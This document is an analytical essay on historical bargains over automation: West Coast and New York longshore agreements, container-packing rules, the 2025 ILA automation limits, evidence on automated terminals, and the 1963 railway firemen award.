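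The members' ages also help explain why so much of the money in the agreement went to men who were about to leave. The registered workforce had been closed to newcomers since 1948, so by the late 1950s many longshoremen were close to retirement. Boyden says they wanted better pensions and dreaded another strike like the one in 1934, though he thinks they could have won one.

The two sides began with a trial in 1959. The employers put $1.5 million into a first fund in return for permission to bring in machines, and agreed to keep the fully registered workforce at its 1958 level, apart from attrition. Gangs stayed the same size for another year.

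### What each side got in 1960

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) abolished the double handling of pallets. It kept the old weight limit for sling loads only where longshoremen built the loads under the same conditions as before. For new cargoes or methods, the employer set the weight, within safe limits. Employers no longer had to hire "unnecessary men". They could cut the men in the hold from eight to four where machines moved the cargo, but they had to add two men to unload cargo by hand and four to load it. With the winch driver and the others on deck and dock, the smallest gang was eight or nine people, so the agreement still required a minimum gang, though a smaller one.

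The union also kept a claim to the work. Employers could decide that nobody needed to sort cargo or build loads on the dock, but if they wanted it done, only longshoremen could do it. The union had given up much of its protection for the number of jobs while still reserving the occupation for its members. That reservation later failed because containers let employers move the work away from the docks.

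The agreement gave each side a way to enforce it. A longshoreman who thought a load was too heavy could file a grievance, but he had to keep working as ordered in the meantime unless the work actually endangered his health or safety. If a union local struck in breach of the agreement or ignored an arbitrator's ruling, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund. Otherwise they owed the fund $5 million a year, about 5% of the longshore payroll, for five and a half years. The total is the $27.5 million that Keesling reports, or $29 million with the 1959 money.

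About $3 million a year was for retirement and death benefits. A man who reached 65 with 25 years' service received $7,920, about a year and a half's basic pay, on top of his pension. He could instead leave between 62 and 65 and draw the money at $220 a month. If work became very scarce, the union and the employers could jointly force men to retire at 62, with an extra $100 a month.

The other $2 million a year funded a wage guarantee of 35 hours' basic pay a week. It applied only if new working methods had reduced the work, not if a recession had reduced trade. If the fund ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion. This capped the employers' liability and left workers with the risk that machines would displace more of them than expected.

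These benefits were for longshoremen and cargo clerks who were already fully registered in 1960, known as "A" men. The agreement barred employers from laying off A men because of the new methods, so their number could fall only by attrition. It offered nothing to "B" men, who had probationary registration, or to casual workers, who had none.

### Heavier loads and a second deal

The wage guarantee never paid out. Trade grew, helped by the Vietnam War, and longshoremen worked 26.7 million hours in 1966, up from 23.8 million in 1960. Average hours never fell below 35 a week. By June 1966 the guarantee money had built up to $13 million, and the union shared it out. Keesling reports that 8,726 A men received $1,223 each.

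Longshoremen in the ships' holds noticed heavier sling loads before they saw many new machines. They called these "Bridges loads" and scrawled complaints about them on pier walls. In 1963 the union began demanding more machinery, but the employers hesitated to pay for it. In June 1965 an arbitrator ordered the companies to supply more forklifts and winches, according to an account quoted in Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023). Employers have less reason to invest in equipment when they can get more work out of the same men, as these employers could for a few years.

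The 1966 renewal ran for five years and cost the employers $6.9 million a year, or $34.5 million in all. The retirement payment rose to $13,000 for men of 62 or older with 25 years' service, so those who had put off retiring until the new deal gained $5,080. To discourage men from holding out for a third agreement, the contract reduced the payment by $83.33 for every month a man worked after qualifying, up to a total deduction of $3,000. If workers expect a better buyout to follow, the current one needs some penalty of this kind, or it will delay the departures it is meant to encourage.

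The new contract had no wage guarantee. After six years in which it had paid nothing, giving it up must have looked cheap.

### Containers and the strike of 1971

A factory can pack a container with its goods and send it across an ocean without anyone unpacking it at a port. According to Waterfront Action, one ship took 11,088 hours of longshore work before containers and about 850 after. West Coast container traffic rose from 494,000 tons in 1960 to 8.7 million in 1970. Hours of longshore work fell by about a quarter between 1966 and 1970, and the men no longer had a guarantee to make up the difference.

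The remaining work was also unevenly shared. From about 1967 employers hired skilled equipment operators as "steady men", who worked for one company instead of taking their turn at the hiring hall. Boyden writes that these men worked long hours for high pay while most of the others had about three days of work a week.

Meanwhile, members of another union, the Teamsters, were packing and unpacking containers at warehouses away from the docks. In 1969 the employers agreed that mixed containers would be loaded onto ships only if longshoremen had packed them. The rule exempted containers packed by a factory, which were the vast majority, according to the 1974 supplement to the *Wage Chronology*.

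The fund was running out as well. In July 1970 its managers began withholding payment on death and disability claims because the money would not last until the contract ended the following June. When the fund closed in 1971, the union estimated the shortfall at about $890,000. The employers paid the outstanding claims in 1972.

Longshoremen closed all 56 Pacific ports on 1 July 1971, in their first coastwide strike in 23 years. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Strike of 1971* (1972) reports that in the last days of bargaining before the strike, the employers offered A men a 35-hour weekly guarantee, while the union wanted 40 hours for A men and 35 for B men. In October President Nixon obtained a court order that sent the men back to work for 80 days. They voted down the employers' final offer by 10,072 to 746 and walked out again in January. The strike ended in February 1972 after 134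 days in all, and the members accepted the settlement by 6,803 to 2,761.

By October the two sides had agreed to guarantee 36 hours for A men and 18 for B men. They still disagreed about whether to cap the employers' liability. The union refused a cap because it would leave its members carrying the same risk as in 1960, but the final contract limited the employers' cost to $5.2 million a year.

From June 1973 the plan could pay out at most $6 million a year, with a weekly limit of one fifty-second of that, or $115,385. At the basic wage of $5.50 an hour, a man with no work at all could claim $198 a week, so the weekly limit would have covered 583 such men in a workforce of about 13,000. Most claims were presumably smaller, since the plan only topped up what a man had earned. If total claims exceeded the limit, everyone's payment shrank, though money left over from quieter weeks in the same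 quarter could make up the difference. The plan could therefore handle a slow decline or a bad month, but not machines displacing a large part of the workforce at once.

The courts weakened the settlement further. Employers had agreed to pay $1 a ton on containers that workers other than longshoremen packed within 50 miles of a port, and to put the money towards the guarantee. A federal judge ruled this charge illegal in May 1972. In June another ruling went against the older requirement that longshoremen pack mixed containers.

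### How much the agreement saved

Keesling's figures come from the employers' records and run from 1960 to 1977. They include only a fifth of dry bulk tonnage, because that cargo needs less handling.

| Year | Cargo (million tons) | Hours worked (millions) | Tons per hour | Payroll ($ millions) | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 0.84 | 98 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 1.17 | 157 | $5.02 |
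| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | 2.01 | 137 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | 4.70 | 187 | $3.31 |

The dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices roughly doubled over the period, so the payroll's buying power fell slightly, but it covered only half as many hours. After inflation, the labour cost of moving a ton fell by about two-thirds.

Keesling estimates that the rise in productivity saved $4.1 billion in labour. For each year, he works out how many hours the cargo would have taken at the 1960 rate, subtracts the hours men actually worked, and multiplies the difference by that year's hourly labour cost. In 1977, for example, 56.5 million tons would have taken 67.5 million hours instead of 12.0 million. At $15.53 an hour, that is a saving of about $860 million. (A footnote in his paper gives a higher total, but the yearly figures do add up to $4.1 billion.)

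This is far too much to credit to the agreement. Only about $160 million of the total had built up by the end of 1966, and nearly four-fifths of the total came from 1972 to 1977, after the mechanization fund had closed. By then containers accounted for much of the gain, and they were also spreading through ports that had no such agreement. Keesling's own investment figures also suggest that the agreement deserves less credit. Pacific ports made 41% of their 1946–72 capital spending in the last seven of those years, compared with 34% nationally. His method also assumes that companies would have shipped almost three times as much cargo even with 1960 handling methods, but much of that cargo was shipped because handling had become so cheap.

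Paul Hartman's *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969) covers the years before containers took over. Keesling cites his estimates that productivity was about 20% above its 1960 level by 1963 and about 32% above it by 1964. Hartman found that the most important cause was the removal of restrictive rules and practices. The dispute over missing forklifts supports this finding, since it suggests that employers were moving more cargo without much new equipment. On this evidence, the old rules may have held productivity back by nearly a third. By 1977 productivity had risen by more than 460%.

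The agreement probably also helped containers arrive sooner. Lincoln Fairley, the ILWU's research director from 1946 to 1967, thought that without it containers would have come more slowly and after more strikes. Boyden argues that the extra profits of the 1960s paid for the container equipment. Neither estimates the size of the effect.

Keesling's method gives a saving of about $160 million up to 1966 for the first agreement alone. He also cites a contemporary estimate of a $120 million net gain to employers, and Carlsson puts the saving at about $200 million. The employers paid $29 million into the fund, so the workers received between about a seventh and a fifth of the savings through it. They gained more through wages, which rose enough that the labour cost per ton, before adjusting for inflation, was slightly higher in 1966 than in 1960. However, the dockworkers could close every port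 on the coast and had work rules that employers badly wanted to remove. Office workers whose employers can bring in AI without their agreement have much less to bargain with.

### A men, B men and casuals

The agreement's main promise to A men held. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) counts 16,428 ILWU longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the coast in 1958 and 11,401 in 1975. Employers could not lay off fully registered men because of higher productivity, so almost a third of the posts disappeared through attrition. A men's average earnings rose from $8,626 in 1970 to $16,410 in 1977, or by roughly a fifth after inflation. They worked somewhat fewer hours than in the 1960s.

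The people who would have taken the vacant posts bore most of the loss. By 1977 the ports used 11.7 million fewer hours of longshore labour a year than in 1960, equal to about 6,500 full-time jobs at 1,800 hours each. Some of the work moved to inland warehouses and factories, where workers did not get the pay and protection of an A man.

B men were already on the docks and did much worse than A men. They could work only when there were more jobs than A men to fill them, and they had no vote in the union. Boyden says they got most of the unpleasant work and had to do it faster. Lim writes in *Battles of the 'B' Longshoremen* that their numbers grew in these years and that many were young and black. They are probably part of the reason the wage guarantee went unused in the early 1960s, because when work was short, they lost hours before A men did.

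In 1963 eighty-two B men lost their jobs. Lim says there was no just cause and describes a 17-year legal fight against both the union and the employers. Other B men eventually became A men, in some cases just as containers were removing the work. The 1972 settlement gave the remaining B men half the A men's guarantee, and from 1973 they could receive up to 24 hours' pay a week if the plan had money left over. Casual workers still had no guarantee.

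### Fairley's verdict and the dissenters

Fairley, who took part in the negotiations, judges the agreement a success in his 1979 book on it, which Air Freight News quotes at length. He calls the longshoremen's setback "only temporary". He writes that more than five years after the plan ended, nobody had been laid off, earnings had risen, and the men had a wage guarantee, a good pension and a rare degree of lifetime security.

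Fairley's account is largely accurate for A men, but it credits the plan with a guarantee that they won in the settlement of their 1971 strike. When they walked out, their fund had run out and their earlier guarantee had ended. His statement that nobody was laid off also leaves out the 82 B men, although they did not lose their jobs directly to machines. He adds that men accepted the new technology partly because it made the work easier. Container cranes did make it easier, but the heavier slings that came first did not.

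Herb Mills, a San Francisco longshoreman who became secretary-treasurer of his union local, objected to the measures behind such verdicts. In *The San Francisco Waterfront*, he writes that the economics of modernization had received much attention while its social consequences had been largely ignored. He had in mind, among other things, the hiring hall, where men met every day and went out together to the same gangs and ships. Over time, he writes in *The Dialogue*, they came to know one another very well. A steady man who reported directly to one company had less of this contact. The earnings figures do not measure that loss, and money could have compensated the men for it only if someone had thought to put a price on it.

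More than a third of the voters opposed the agreement in 1960, and Carlsson says the younger men were its sharpest critics. Eric Hoffer, a longshoreman and well-known writer, argued that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" the conditions an earlier one had handed down. His objection is more convincing as a complaint about who sold the rules than as a case for keeping them unchanged, because trucks were already taking cargo from the ports and containers would have come anyway. A worker who sells her own right to a job can refuse a bad offer, but on the docks a majority sold everyone's rights. The men who voted no lost the rules too, and the B men and the longshoremen of the 1970s had no vote.

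## Income guarantees and automation limits on the East and Gulf Coast docks

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which organises ports from Maine to Texas, accepted smaller work gangs in New York in return for a guaranteed yearly income. Employers there agreed to pay regular longshoremen for a minimum number of hours a year from 1966, whether or not there was work. The union also tried to reserve the packing of containers for its members, and its main contract has banned fully automated equipment since 2018.

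### Smaller gangs for a guaranteed income

A standard New York gang had 20 men: eight in the ship's hold, four on deck and eight on the dock. *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement* describes what Stowe and his staff saw when they studied the port for the US Department of Labor in 1963 and 1964. All 20 men had work only when those on the dock were sorting cargo as it came off the ship. Loading needed only two men on the dock. At most piers the employer could move four of the other six into the hold, which left two idle, but at some he could not. An employer with a single car to unload might have to pay an automobile checker for eight hours and could not give him any other checking.

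The New York Shipping Association, which represented the employers, had been trying to shrink the gang since 1962. In its *Statement of Position on Behalf of International Longshoremen's Association, AFL-CIO* (1964), the ILA refused to consider losing any jobs without a guaranteed annual wage. A federal panel of three mediators split over this demand. Two wanted to cut the gangs first, study a full guarantee later, and meanwhile assure each man 75% of his earnings from an earlier period. The union objected that 75% of a low income was not enough to live on, and that several piers had been closed for part of that period. The third mediator, Theodore Kheel, proposed guaranteeing every regular worker 1,600 hours' pay.

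The final agreement followed Kheel's recommendations. Gangs would shrink to 18 men on 1 April 1966, the day the guarantee began, and to 17 in October 1967. The union also agreed to give up 250 hatch checkers' jobs through attrition. Its members voted the contract down in January 1965 and went on strike. Time's *They'd Rather Strike Than Work* valued the guarantee at $5,800 a year and reported that the men feared for their jobs and resented an increase in union dues. Union leaders then explained the terms, partly by answering members' questions on the radio, and New York members accepted them in a second vote.

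The bargain suited an ageing workforce. Nearly 28% of New York's longshore workers were 55 or older, so employers could expect many to leave within a decade. The two sides also agreed to ask the port's regulator to stop registering new workers. As on the West Coast, the people who would have joined later had no part in the deal.

### How the guarantee worked

To qualify for the income guarantee, a longshoreman needed 700 paid hours in the previous year. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972), employers made up the difference between his income and the pay for 1,600 hours at the basic rate. They counted his earnings, holiday and vacation pay, and unemployment benefits as income, and took eight hours off the guarantee for each day he failed to report or refused work.

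Suppose a longshoreman earned the equivalent of 1,000 hours' basic pay in the year starting in October 1966, received another 150 hours' worth for holidays and vacation, and missed five days without an excuse. He could claim 1,600 − 1,000 − 150 − 40 = 410 hours. At the basic rate of $3.54 an hour, that was about $1,450, less any unemployment benefit.

In 1961–62, the guarantee would have raised the incomes of about 7,500 of the port's 27,134 workers, or 28%. Another 55% already worked more than 1,600 hours and had no immediate need of it, and the remaining 17% worked fewer than 700 hours and would not have qualified.

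The formula gave these men little reason to look for more work. If a man expected to finish the year below 1,600 hours, an extra hour's pay reduced his guarantee by the same amount. Only the penalty for missing work gave him a reason to accept a job. The penalty also discouraged him from leaving the docks, because he could not report for work there while holding another job. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, this kind of side effect is a reason to withdraw support faster. But the New York guarantee rose in 1969 to 2,080 hours, a full year at 40 hours a week. Other ports followed at lower levels or on stricter terms.

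| Port | First guarantee | Hours guaranteed by October 1970 | Value at $4.60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1966 | 2,080 | $9,568 |
| Boston | 1966 | 2,080 | $9,568 |
| Philadelphia | 1966 | 1,800 | $8,280 |
| Baltimore | 1969 | 1,800 | $8,280 |
| Hampton Roads, Virginia | 1969 | 1,700 | $7,820 |

Boston's guarantee excluded anyone hired after 1 October 1968, which made it a clear case of grandfathering. South Atlantic employers guaranteed only 1,000 hours from February 1973, as Crenshaw explained to North Carolina's unemployment office in *Interpretation No. 248*.

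Ports could guarantee incomes only if they knew who their regular workers were. New York had kept a register since 1953 and removed men who rarely worked. Stowe found that in Charleston, Jacksonville, Mobile and Galveston, more than three-quarters of the workforce worked fewer than 700 hours a year, and more than half worked fewer than 100. Those ports would first have had to decide which of these people counted as longshoremen. A government guaranteeing the incomes of freelance translators or part-time drivers would likewise have to decide who qualified.

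### What became of the guarantee

The port's workforce roughly halved over the next two decades. The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor, a two-state agency that licensed dockworkers and investigated crime, counted about 13,200 longshoremen, checkers and other dockworkers in June 1980 (*Annual Report 1979-1980*). In the year to September 1979, 11,065 longshoremen and checkers averaged $24,029 in income, up 12.4% on the year before. That figure includes payments under the guarantee as well as wages, so it shows that incomes held up but not how much of the money came from work.

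In 1970–71, the guarantee could cost employers up to $9,568 for each man with no work at all, or almost $10 million a year for a thousand such men, before accounting for unemployment benefit. Under the NYSA-ILA contract for 2004–2010, employers funded the guarantee through assessments paid to their association. Like the West Coast fund, this arrangement protects workers if one employer fails. It also lets a company that brings in new machines shift part of the cost of the men it no longer needs onto its competitors.

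The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor's *Annual Report 2011–2012* claims that many workers joined the industry just before the guarantee began and could then draw pay for doing nothing. The commission was openly hostile to the union, but the 700-hour test did make this possible, since one year's work was enough to pass it. Boston's cut-off date prevented the problem. New York longshoremen took a dispute over the plan to a federal appeals court in 1986, where Judge Mahoney described the plan's purpose as easing the widespread unemployment that containers had caused.

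That same year, longshoremen on the Delaware River voted 787 to 353 for a contract that cut the size of crews and made fewer men eligible for the guarantee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dockworkers Accept Pact With Pay Freeze* (1986). New York still had its fund in 2004, officially for men who had lost work to containers, although someone who was 30 when the guarantee began would by then have been 68. The fund, meant for one generation, later paid emergency benefits to dockworkers who lost work during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Civic Intelligence's *Nysa-Ila Gai Fund*, a profile in a directory of non-profit organisations.

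The guarantee did not end overstaffing either. The 2004 contract still required employers to hire three crane operators for every one working and six truck drivers for every four working. Some of the extra workers covered rest breaks, because New York gangs stayed with a ship around the clock until they had finished it. But the Waterfront Commission reported that relief workers drew full pay even when they were not at the port. In May 2012 a terminal tried to fire two men who had not worked full shifts for weeks, and the union nearly stopped the port with a slowdown until the terminal took them back.

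The men lost more than money when they lost their work. In *Working Class Community of Informal Resistance*, DiFazio (1981) studied the daily lives of senior Brooklyn longshoremen on the guarantee and how they kept a working-class community going once they were cut off from the workplace. Herb Mills had raised the same concern in San Francisco.

### Who may pack a container

Longshoremen lose the most work to containers when other people pack them. In 1958 ILA members refused to handle containers that non-members had loaded away from the piers. The dispute resumed in 1968, when the union demanded that its members pack and unpack all containers away from the piers except those with a manufacturer's label.

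The employers offered the ILA the work on containers that held several customers' goods and were packed in the port area. The union refused because it expected companies to open packing depots just outside that area. A draft agreement in December 1968 extended the area to 50 miles from New York. The union rejected it because freight companies in other port cities could still pack containers and send them through New York, taking work from longshoremen in those cities. In January 1969 the two sides agreed on a clause that also protected the other ports.

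Under the rules that developed from this clause, longshoremen had to empty and repack a container at the pier if outside workers had filled it with several owners' goods within 50 miles of the port. A manufacturer could still have its own staff pack its own goods. A packing company could also avoid the rule by moving beyond the 50-mile limit, which was worthwhile if the extra trucking cost less than paying longshoremen to repack the containers. A geographic limit protects office work even less, because moving that work elsewhere adds no trucking costs.

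Truckers and warehouse companies complained that the union was taking their work, and the National Labor Relations Board agreed with them. In 1980 the Supreme Court told the board to reconsider, starting from the work longshoremen had traditionally done. In 1985 the Court upheld the rules as a lawful way to preserve that work, even where containers had made it unnecessary. But the rules also had to comply with shipping law, and in 1987 the Federal Maritime Commission ruled that they discriminated unlawfully against some shippers. An appeals court upheld that decision the following year.

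### The 2025 contract

ILA members struck for three days in October 2024, their first coastwide strike since 1977. They went back to work with a promised 62% raise but no agreement on automation. The union and port employers reached one in January 2025, and members overwhelmingly approved the contract in February (Wiseman, 2025, *U.S. dockworkers approve a 6-year contract that will avoid a strike*). It covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports and runs until 30 September 2030 (Chirls, *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*).

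The raise averages about 8.4% a year over six years. An industry executive told S&P Global that it would cost container shipping $3.2 billion a year and that American consumers would pay all of it. That is about $133,000 a year for each of the 24,000 workers, which seems high for a raise that arrives in steps. This cost comes from the higher wages and would exist even if the contract allowed every kind of machine.

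The limits on automation developed over several contracts. Dennis Daggett, executive vice-president of the ILA, said during the negotiations that in the early 2000s employers only had to give 120 days' notice of new equipment. The union won protections for the workforce in the 2012–13 talks and a ban on full automation in 2018. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the new contract keeps the ban, which covers equipment "devoid of human interaction". Employers and the union must agree on any other new technology, and an arbitrator decides if they cannot.

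The ban still allows a lot of automation. Daggett estimates that the semi-automated cranes used to stack containers do 95% of their work without an operator. An operator takes over only for the last six feet, when the crane lowers a container onto a truck. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, operators do this by video, so one person can handle several cranes. A law or contract that requires a human "in the loop" will therefore protect very few jobs unless it limits how many machines each person may supervise.

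The new contract partly deals with this by adding one job for every semi-automated crane, including those already in use. The Port of Virginia has 116 and plans to add 36, which would mean 152 jobs. Labor Notes points out that the terminals will still need fewer people than they would with ordinary cranes. In New Jersey the new jobs are in maintenance, so a crane operator who loses work may not be qualified for them. But the jobs remain after their holders retire, so they help new workers more than the old income guarantee did.

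Workers will also get more from container royalties, which employers pay on each ton of containerised cargo. An arbitration board introduced them in 1960 to compensate ILA members for lost work, at between 35 cents and $1 a ton. Employers later set a tonnage limit and kept half the royalties above it, but under the new contract they pay on the full tonnage. At busy ports this could be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker. Royalties give dockworkers a share of the gains from containers without requiring unnecessary work. They may also affect how the union bargains, because it takes 10% of royalties in dues but only 0.9% of ordinary pay.

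### Whether automated ports handle more cargo

The cost of the ban depends on what automated equipment would achieve, and nobody has measured this well. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, looked for studies published since 2018 for its report *Port Infrastructure* (2024) and found too few to draw broad conclusions. It also lacked data on the effects of automation and relied mainly on interviews with 34 ports, terminal operators and other organisations, many of which had an interest in the answer.

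Most of them thought automation could increase a terminal's capacity, partly because automated cranes can stack containers more tightly. But two operators, one American and one foreign, told GAO that after several years their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment. Some automated cranes cannot work in fog or heavy rain, and they need human help when something unexpected happens. They agreed more about simpler technology, such as gates that read a truck's details automatically. All ten of the largest American container ports used some technology of this kind.

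Four of those ten ports had automated equipment for moving containers, compared with nine of the ten foreign ports that GAO examined. Union contracts explain part of the difference, because some require a minimum number of workers, which reduces the savings from automation. The foreign ports also handle more cargo, and many of them move containers from one ship to another, which is easier to automate than loading trucks. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what American ports would gain by dropping their work rules.

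Los Angeles and Long Beach offer a closer comparison, because automated and conventional terminals run side by side there under the same West Coast contract. PMA (2019), a publication of the West Coast employers' association, cites a 2008 deal in which the union accepted that robots would replace some equipment operators, and in return its members got the work of maintaining the machines. One terminal introduced automated equipment in 2014 and another in 2016. Two studies published in 2022 reached seemingly opposite conclusions about what happened to jobs at these terminals.

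Michael Nacht and Larry Henry, whose study the employers paid for, found that paid hours at the two automated terminals rose by 31.5% between 2015 and 2021. The Economic Roundtable, a research firm working for the West Coast union, estimated that automation had eliminated between 572 and 627 jobs, or nearly 5% of about 13,000 dockworkers. According to the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024), the firm based its estimate on how many hours of work each container took and whether work on the docks had shrunk compared with work on board the ships, which is harder to automate.

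Both findings can be right. For example, a port might have two terminals that each handle 100 containers a day, with an hour of labour per container. If one automates, cuts the labour to 40 minutes per container, and takes over all the other's cargo, its daily labour rises by a third, from 100 hours to 133, while the port's total falls from 200 hours to 133.

Something similar happened in Los Angeles and Long Beach, though on a smaller scale. The two automated terminals' share of the ports' containers doubled from 9% in 2013 to about 18%, mostly because cargo moved there from conventional terminals. Total traffic grew by more than 30% between 2015 and 2021. If the two terminals handled about 2.6 times as many containers with only 31.5% more hours, each container took roughly half as much labour. (The periods do not match exactly, so this is a rough estimate.)

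The employers' figure therefore shows that the automated terminals were busy, but not that automation created work. The union's figure is closer to what matters, which is how many people the same cargo would have employed without automation. But it exaggerates the loss if some of that cargo would otherwise have gone to ports outside California. The number of union dockworkers at the two ports also grew by 11.2% between 2015 and 2021, although traffic grew much faster.

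Neither count shows whether automation helps a port handle more cargo. A terminal can double its traffic by taking its neighbour's customers without increasing the port's total. When the Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation simulated further automation, it assumed a 10% gain in productivity, even though productivity had fallen by 7% to 15% at some automated ports elsewhere. Even with that assumption, it estimated between 3,480 and 6,450 fewer jobs after ten years than without automation. The port of Auckland, in New Zealand, abandoned its automation programme after productivity fell.

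Automation can be profitable even when the machines are slow, if they replace enough workers. At one Sydney terminal, the workforce fell from 436 to 213 within two years of automated vehicles arriving. In such a case, a ban denies the operator the wage savings, but ships may be loaded just as quickly without the machines. Everyone else loses more from a ban at a crowded port that needs to stack containers more tightly.

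The ban can also deter investment beyond the end of the contract. Port officials told GAO that automated equipment for moving containers could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself. The ILA's contract lasts six years, so an operator considering such equipment has to guess what the union will accept in the next two or three contracts.

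## Surplus jobs on the railways and in newspaper printing

Firemen on American locomotives and newspaper printers lost their main task to new machines, whereas longshoremen still had cargo to move after containers arrived. Firemen had fed the furnaces of steam engines, and diesel engines have no furnace. Printers had set type, which computers began to do instead. Unions kept both groups in work for years afterward. The firemen's union had to fight over the jobs in every decade from the 1930s to the 1980s, while New York's printers settled the matter in a single contract in 1974.

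### A promise made when diesels were rare

The fireman on a steam locomotive stoked the fire and also watched the track and signals from the left side of the cab, because the engineer sat on the right. Railroads were running some electric locomotives without firemen by 1910, and they did the same with some diesel engines in freight yards during the 1920s. In the 1930s they began to use diesels on fast passenger trains. Several railroads routinely assigned firemen to these trains, and others did so only after long negotiations and a strike threat, according to Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), a panel that President Reagan appointed late in the dispute.

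In February 1937 most of the country's railroads signed the National Diesel Agreement with the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen. It required a fireman on nearly all diesels, except the lightest yard engines. This cost very little at the time, because the large railroads owned only 218 diesels, compared with 43,624 steam locomotives. Six of the nine railroads on the negotiating committee owned no diesels. The railroads would never have agreed to reserve tens of thousands of surplus posts, but the rule they accepted for a few hundred also covered every diesel they bought afterwards.

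By about 1960 the railroads had replaced all their steam engines. The union had struck for six days in 1950 to get a second fireman on some diesels. The strike failed, but the railroads signed a new agreement that kept one fireman on almost all diesels. In 1956 they proposed ending the requirement on freight and yard engines, but they dropped the idea as part of a three-year truce and revived it in 1959. By then they were losing traffic to trucks, buses and planes, and they launched a publicity campaign against featherbedding, which they said cost them $500 million a year (Time's *The Featherbedding Fight*).

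### Who watches the left side of the track

The union argued that trains were less safe without a fireman. In *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Chicago, B. & Q*, a federal judge in Washington explained that both sides wanted firemen to stay on passenger trains, where somebody had to watch the left side (Holtzoff, 1964). On freight trains, the head brakeman usually rode in the cab with the engineer, and the railroads said he could do the watching. The union had a more specific argument for keeping firemen in the yards, where a man on the left could relay signals and look out for danger when curves or buildings blocked the engineer's view.

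President Eisenhower set up a commission on railroad work rules in November 1960, with five members each from the railroads, the unions and the public. After 96 days of hearings and more than 15,000 pages of testimony, it concluded in February 1962 that thousands of firemen were not essential to safety or efficiency. A Canadian royal commission had already reached the same conclusion about freight and yard diesels, and the Canadian firemen had then agreed to let trains run without them.

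The neutral members of every later panel agreed that most freight and yard diesels could run without a fireman, but not all of them agreed that firemen were idle. The arbitrators of 1963 found no evidence for the railroads' charge that firemen did no useful work, and wrote that it was "frequently and irresponsibly made". Firemen did useful work, such as keeping a lookout and helping the engineer, but another crew member could do most of it.

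By 1970 the union had new evidence, including charts that linked rising accident rates to the loss of firemen and medical testimony about the stress on engineers who worked without a fireman. The railroads replied that the accident figures had little to do with firemen. Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), a panel appointed by President Nixon, did not find the union's evidence compelling. Other things had changed on the railroads since 1963, so a rise in accidents was weak evidence by itself. A comparison of similar runs with and without a fireman would have been more persuasive.

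### The award of 1963

Eisenhower's commission proposed that railroads hire no new firemen for freight and yard work. Firemen with at least ten years' seniority would keep their jobs. The others would leave with between three months' and a year's notice and a payment based on length of service. A man with five years' service would receive 60% of his former pay for 36 months, or 1.8 years' pay in total, and could keep whatever he earned elsewhere. The railroads would also pay for two years of training.

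The unions rejected this plan and most of those that followed. In the summer of 1963, with a national rail strike days away, Congress passed *Public Law 88-108*. The law banned the strike and sent the dispute, along with another over the size of the rest of the train crew, to a board of seven arbitrators. *Time* noted that Congress had never before imposed arbitration in peacetime.

The board announced its award on 26 November 1963. Under it, railroads could run 90% of freight and yard jobs in each district without firemen, and the union could choose the 10% that would keep them. Each fireman's treatment depended on his seniority and how regularly he had been working.

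| Fireman's record | Treatment under the award |
|---|---|
| Two years' service or less | Dismissal with severance, in some cases as much as six months' pay |
| More than two years' service, but no work in the past two years | Dismissal without severance |
| More than two years' service, but only part-time work | A choice between severance and staying on for jobs the railroad had to fill |
| Two to ten years | His job, unless the railroad offered a comparable one, with earnings guaranteed for five years and moving costs paid |
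| More than ten years | Work until he died, retired or resigned |

The unions had gained something by holding out. Under the commission's plan, a man with five years' service would have left with a payment, but the award let him stay in work, though possibly in a different railroad job.

Holtzoff (1966) ruled in *Bangor & Aroostook Railroad v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen* that a railroad had to keep enough positions for all its protected firemen, who had jobs for life, but did not have to keep any particular position. He gave the example of a district with 50 firemen's positions, of which the railroad must fill 15 because they are on passenger trains, say, or among the union's 10%. When a man in one of the 15 retires, the railroad can move a protected fireman into his place instead of hiring someone, which eliminates one of the 35 surplus positions. If nobody volunteers,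 the railroad must move the man with the least seniority. Holtzoff conceded that this would be hard on some of the firemen, and he made an exception for older men who were no longer fit for the work of a hostler, who moves engines around a depot.

This arrangement cut the surplus faster than waiting for men in surplus jobs to leave, because every departure in the district reduced it. It also closed the occupation to newcomers until the protected men had filled all the required positions.

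### What happened to the firemen

By the time the award expired at the end of March 1966, railroads had eliminated about 18,000 firemen's jobs, roughly 60% of those it covered. They also paid about $36 million in separation benefits and gave comparable jobs to 1,200 former firemen, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. the Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (Leventhal, 1967).

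These figures suggest that more firemen lost their jobs than people had expected. When the award came out, The Harvard Crimson (1963) reported that only 3,500 of 40,000 firemen would lose their jobs and that most of the others would stay until they died, retired, quit or got another offer. But $36 million divided among 3,500 men would be more than $10,000 each, probably over a year's pay. Since the newest men received six months' pay at most, the railroads must have paid off several thousand more than the newspaper expected.

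The official accounts also differ on whether the 18,000 were jobs eliminated (Emergency Board No. 177) or firemen terminated (Emergency Board No. 208). The difference matters because eliminating a job left vacant by a retirement put nobody out of work. Some of the 18,000 jobs must have disappeared this way, but two years is a short time for attrition, and the size of the payments suggests that many men left because of the award.

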